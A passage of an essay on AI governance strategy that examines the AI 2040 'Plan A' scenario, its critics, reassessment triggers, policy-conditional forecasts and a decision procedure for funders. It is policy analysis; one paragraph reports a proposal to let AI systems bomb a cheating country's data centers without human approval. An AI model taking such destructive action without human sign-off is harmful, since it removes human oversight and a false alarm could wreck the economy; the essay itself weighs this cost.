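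Discovering a missing piece early is much more useful when the piece takes years to build. But writing a scenario doesn't show that the plan is good. AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint in a bid for a construction contract, which a client should demand but which doesn't entitle the builder to the job. A detailed story can also make its writers too confident or too attached to one future. One reader of the essay objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, so a country's interests may be a poor guide to what its government will do.

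### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2040* scenario in July 2026. According to the announcement, governments in the scenario delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They move these chips to data centers that each side can inspect, and AI companies must publish their research methods. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses AI development once systems are about as capable as the best human experts. These systems, under heavy guard, then spend years working on alignment before anyone builds something smarter.

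Rodriguez and Cox report that the team behind Plan A gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of being adopted, and that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports slightly lower odds of adoption, 3–15%, and the team's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years.

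The possible collapse matters because of what the countries build in the meantime. During the pause they hold back new algorithms but keep adding chips, so that they can make AI more capable by using bigger models, which may be easier to align. Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. By his reading of the plan, total computing power grows 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The team estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would therefore be about

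5⁴ = 625

times as fast as without the deal. What would have taken a year could take less than a day.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous someone thinks the world is without a deal. Treat the 48% as the chance of a complete collapse, and suppose that a deal that holds cuts the risk of catastrophe to a third. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% without a deal should then reject the plan if a collapse would raise the risk above about 17%:

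0.52 × 3.3% + 0.48 × 17% ≈ 10%

A forecaster who starts at 60% should accept the plan no matter how bad a collapse would be, because the overall risk would be 58% even if a collapse made catastrophe certain. Dry tinder is therefore a crux only for the first forecaster.

Plan A tries to solve the problem by making the chips easy to destroy. America's new data centers would be in Mongolia and China's in Canada, each within easy reach of the other side's forces. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centers. Davidson doubts that anyone would notice cheating and respond quickly enough, but he worries most that the honest side might choose not to respond. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation. Under Plan A, that expectation would discourage the honest side from attacking the cheater, since it would then lose its own data centers, and eventually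 most of its robot-run economy.

He suggests the reverse, freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. He isn't sure that this is safer, but it would be easier to undo. Countries could build more chips later if they wanted them, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. If the important facts will become clearer with time, that is a good reason to start with the option that leaves the other one open. One of the team counters, in a comment on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, that algorithms leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do.

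The disagreement is productive because both sides can say what would settle it. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, argues that building more data centers makes sense only if scaling quickly has big benefits and if inspections and the threat of destruction are both reliable. If any of these conditions failed, the recommendation would reverse. The team would prefer a complete halt to AI progress, which it calls Plan S, if the deal would be stable and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety.

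The list of suggestions for further work also separates some details the plan needs from others it doesn't. In the story, countries resume training in January 2030, but they could do so later. The plan depends more on the countries eventually agreeing about whether they can prevent the theft of model weights.

Other critics reject the plan's premises. Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. Plan A assumes wise American leaders, so the scenario can test whether the plan would work if America adopted it, but not whether America would adopt it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, collects many more objections. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the whole picture of superintelligence implausible. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers,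 but that trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt.

### When to look again

A plan that depends on uncertain facts should specify what would make people reconsider it. Sarma and colleagues recommend "reassessment triggers" that anyone can observe. They suggest that officials who assume advanced AI is decades away should revise that assumption if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI does most of the work in more than half of AI research.

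Different decisions need different triggers. Security rules should respond to a model's capabilities before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but governments have to set up the benefits and training schemes beforehand because that takes years.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating triggers as trip wires for an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what crossing it means. Using a trigger to call a meeting is more realistic than using it to commit a government to act.

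But a meeting takes time. Davidson suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, highly reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb a cheater's data centers without human approval, because a few days of deliberation might be fatal. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the economy. For most decisions, an earlier trigger is the better solution. Alexander says the inspection technology in Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, so a warning six months before a deal would come too late.

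### Forecasts for each choice

A government that hears there is a 20% chance of some disaster learns little about what to do. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why decision-makers have used forecasts so little. They recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies.

Such *policy-conditional* forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI turns out to be frightening. If it does, governments sign a safety treaty 80% of the time, and the treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 30%. If AI is reassuring instead, they sign one only 10% of the time, and it lowers the risk from 5% to 4%. A perfectly accurate forecaster would put the risk at about 24% if there is a treaty and 8% if there isn't. The treaty reduces the risk in both cases, but it looks harmful because governments mostly sign it when the risk is already high.

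A forecast conditional on a policy may reflect when governments act more than whether their actions help. To avoid this, the forecaster can give separate estimates for the frightening and reassuring cases, or imagine that governments adopt the treaty for an unrelated reason, such as an election decided by petrol prices.

### What can go wrong

Work on cruxes can draw attention to whatever is easiest to measure. A question that a forecasting site can settle next year is more attractive than one about the goals of a future AI system, even if the second matters far more. The same bias can affect policies. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can count the innovations that excessive regulation prevented, which makes those losses easy to neglect when compared with vivid disasters.

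Funders can reduce this bias by estimating how valuable an answer would be before considering how to get it. If a question is valuable but nobody can answer it, the best project may be to develop a way of measuring it. If that is impossible too, funders should keep the question on the list, marked as a gap, so that they don't replace it with an easier one.

Effort can also go into the wrong branch. Plan A puts a great deal of thought into a scenario it describes as unlikely, and work on a branch may push it in an unexpected direction. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the inspection equipment backfires, perhaps because one side uses it for spying, and lowers the odds of a lasting deal by as much as it was meant to raise them. The average improvement then falls from 20 percentage points to about 7, and the value from 2 units to about 0.7, which is less than the value of the campaign.

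One reply is that parts of a plan may be useful even if the whole plan is never carried out. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Mowshowitz counts among the plan's team, says that inspections and openness about research would achieve a lot by themselves. The team also wants people to write equally detailed scenarios for rival plans, including a full halt, limits on chips and a single international AI project. That would reduce the risk of becoming attached to one story, but it takes a lot of work. Where a good model exists, scenario discovery is an easier check.

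### Would a more robust measure be better?

The most serious objection to work on cruxes is that people should do things that help in many futures instead of looking for the decisive branch. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments, whatever they believe about when advanced AI will arrive, hire technical experts, build the capacity to test AI systems, track trends and maintain forums for international talks.

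The funder example helps show when this is right. Suppose a robust project is worth 7.5 whether or not models still write out their plans. That beats choosing A now, which is worth 6.8. But finding out first is worth 9.2, so she should still pay up to 1.7 for the answer before committing. If the robust project were worth only 6, she should prefer A to it even if she can't find out first.

Robust action is therefore better when nobody can learn the answer in time, when people can't even guess the probabilities, or when a specialised measure does only slightly better in its own branch and much worse elsewhere. Targeting makes more sense when a specialised measure does far more good than a general one and there is still time to find out which branch is coming or to influence it.

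But few measures are robust in every future. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AI reaches human level within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready. Building institutions slowly relies on AI progress being slow too. A funder who calls a project robust should say which futures it covers, and these should include at least one inconvenient future.

### Has any of this improved a decision?

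There is some evidence that this work changes what people do, but very little that it makes their decisions better. The AI Futures Project changed its priorities after noticing the missing inspection technology. Alexander says he recently recommended grants to organisations developing it, but he helped write *AI 2027* and parts of Plan A, and he doesn't say whether he would have recommended the grants anyway. In the July interview, Kokotajlo said he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which is a change from the sequence in the published story.

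Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2027* as a scenario read by millions, including the American vice president. That shows a scenario can reach powerful people, but not what those people did differently after reading it. A warning that changes policy may also prevent the events that would have tested it.

Medicine has more experience with valuing information, but even there it is far from routine. Minelli and Baio (2015) wrote in *Value of Information* that health funders mostly set research priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties, with little formal assessment of value for money.

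One pilot study did bring such estimates into real decisions. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) estimated the return on nine proposed cancer trials and gave the figures to the 12 members of the committee that decides which proposals go forward for national funding. The members scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5. A study like this can test whether the figures influence a committee, but not whether the committee chose better trials, which depends on what the trials find and what would have happened without them.

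AI safety funders could run a similar test cheaply. They could give a random half of their reviewers an analysis of the cruxes behind each proposal, then record what every reviewer would fund and why. After two years, people who don't know which reviewers had the analysis could judge whose choices held up better. This would be better evidence than anything available now, though it wouldn't measure the effect on catastrophic risk.

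### A procedure for a researcher or funder

1. **Start with the decision.** Write down the options, including the best robust one, and the last date on which the choice can still be made.
2. **Ask what each answer would change.** For every proposed crux, write down what you would choose after a yes and after a no. If the choice is the same, drop the question for this decision, however interesting it is.
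3. **Put rough numbers on the rest.** Estimate how much better the choice would be with the answer, allowing for errors in the answer and the cost of waiting. Repeat the sum with pessimistic and optimistic figures. If the ranking changes, find out which guess is responsible.
4. **Decide whether to investigate, influence or watch.** Investigate a fact that is already settled but unknown. For a branch that people can still move, multiply the chance of reaching it by the change you could make and by the difference between the outcomes, and include the chance of making things worse. If the crux is only a symptom, watch it.
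5. **Write at least a page of story in which the project makes the difference.** Give the other characters to someone who wants the project to fail. Look for anything that would have to exist before the story starts, as the inspection technology did.
6. **Compare the result with the robust option.** If they are close, choose the one that is easier to reverse.
7. **Set a trigger for changing course.** Name the observation, the person who will check for it and how often. Make sure that it would come early enough to leave time to act.
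8. **Keep a dated record.** Note what you expected to happen and what you would have done without the analysis. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell later whether it helped.
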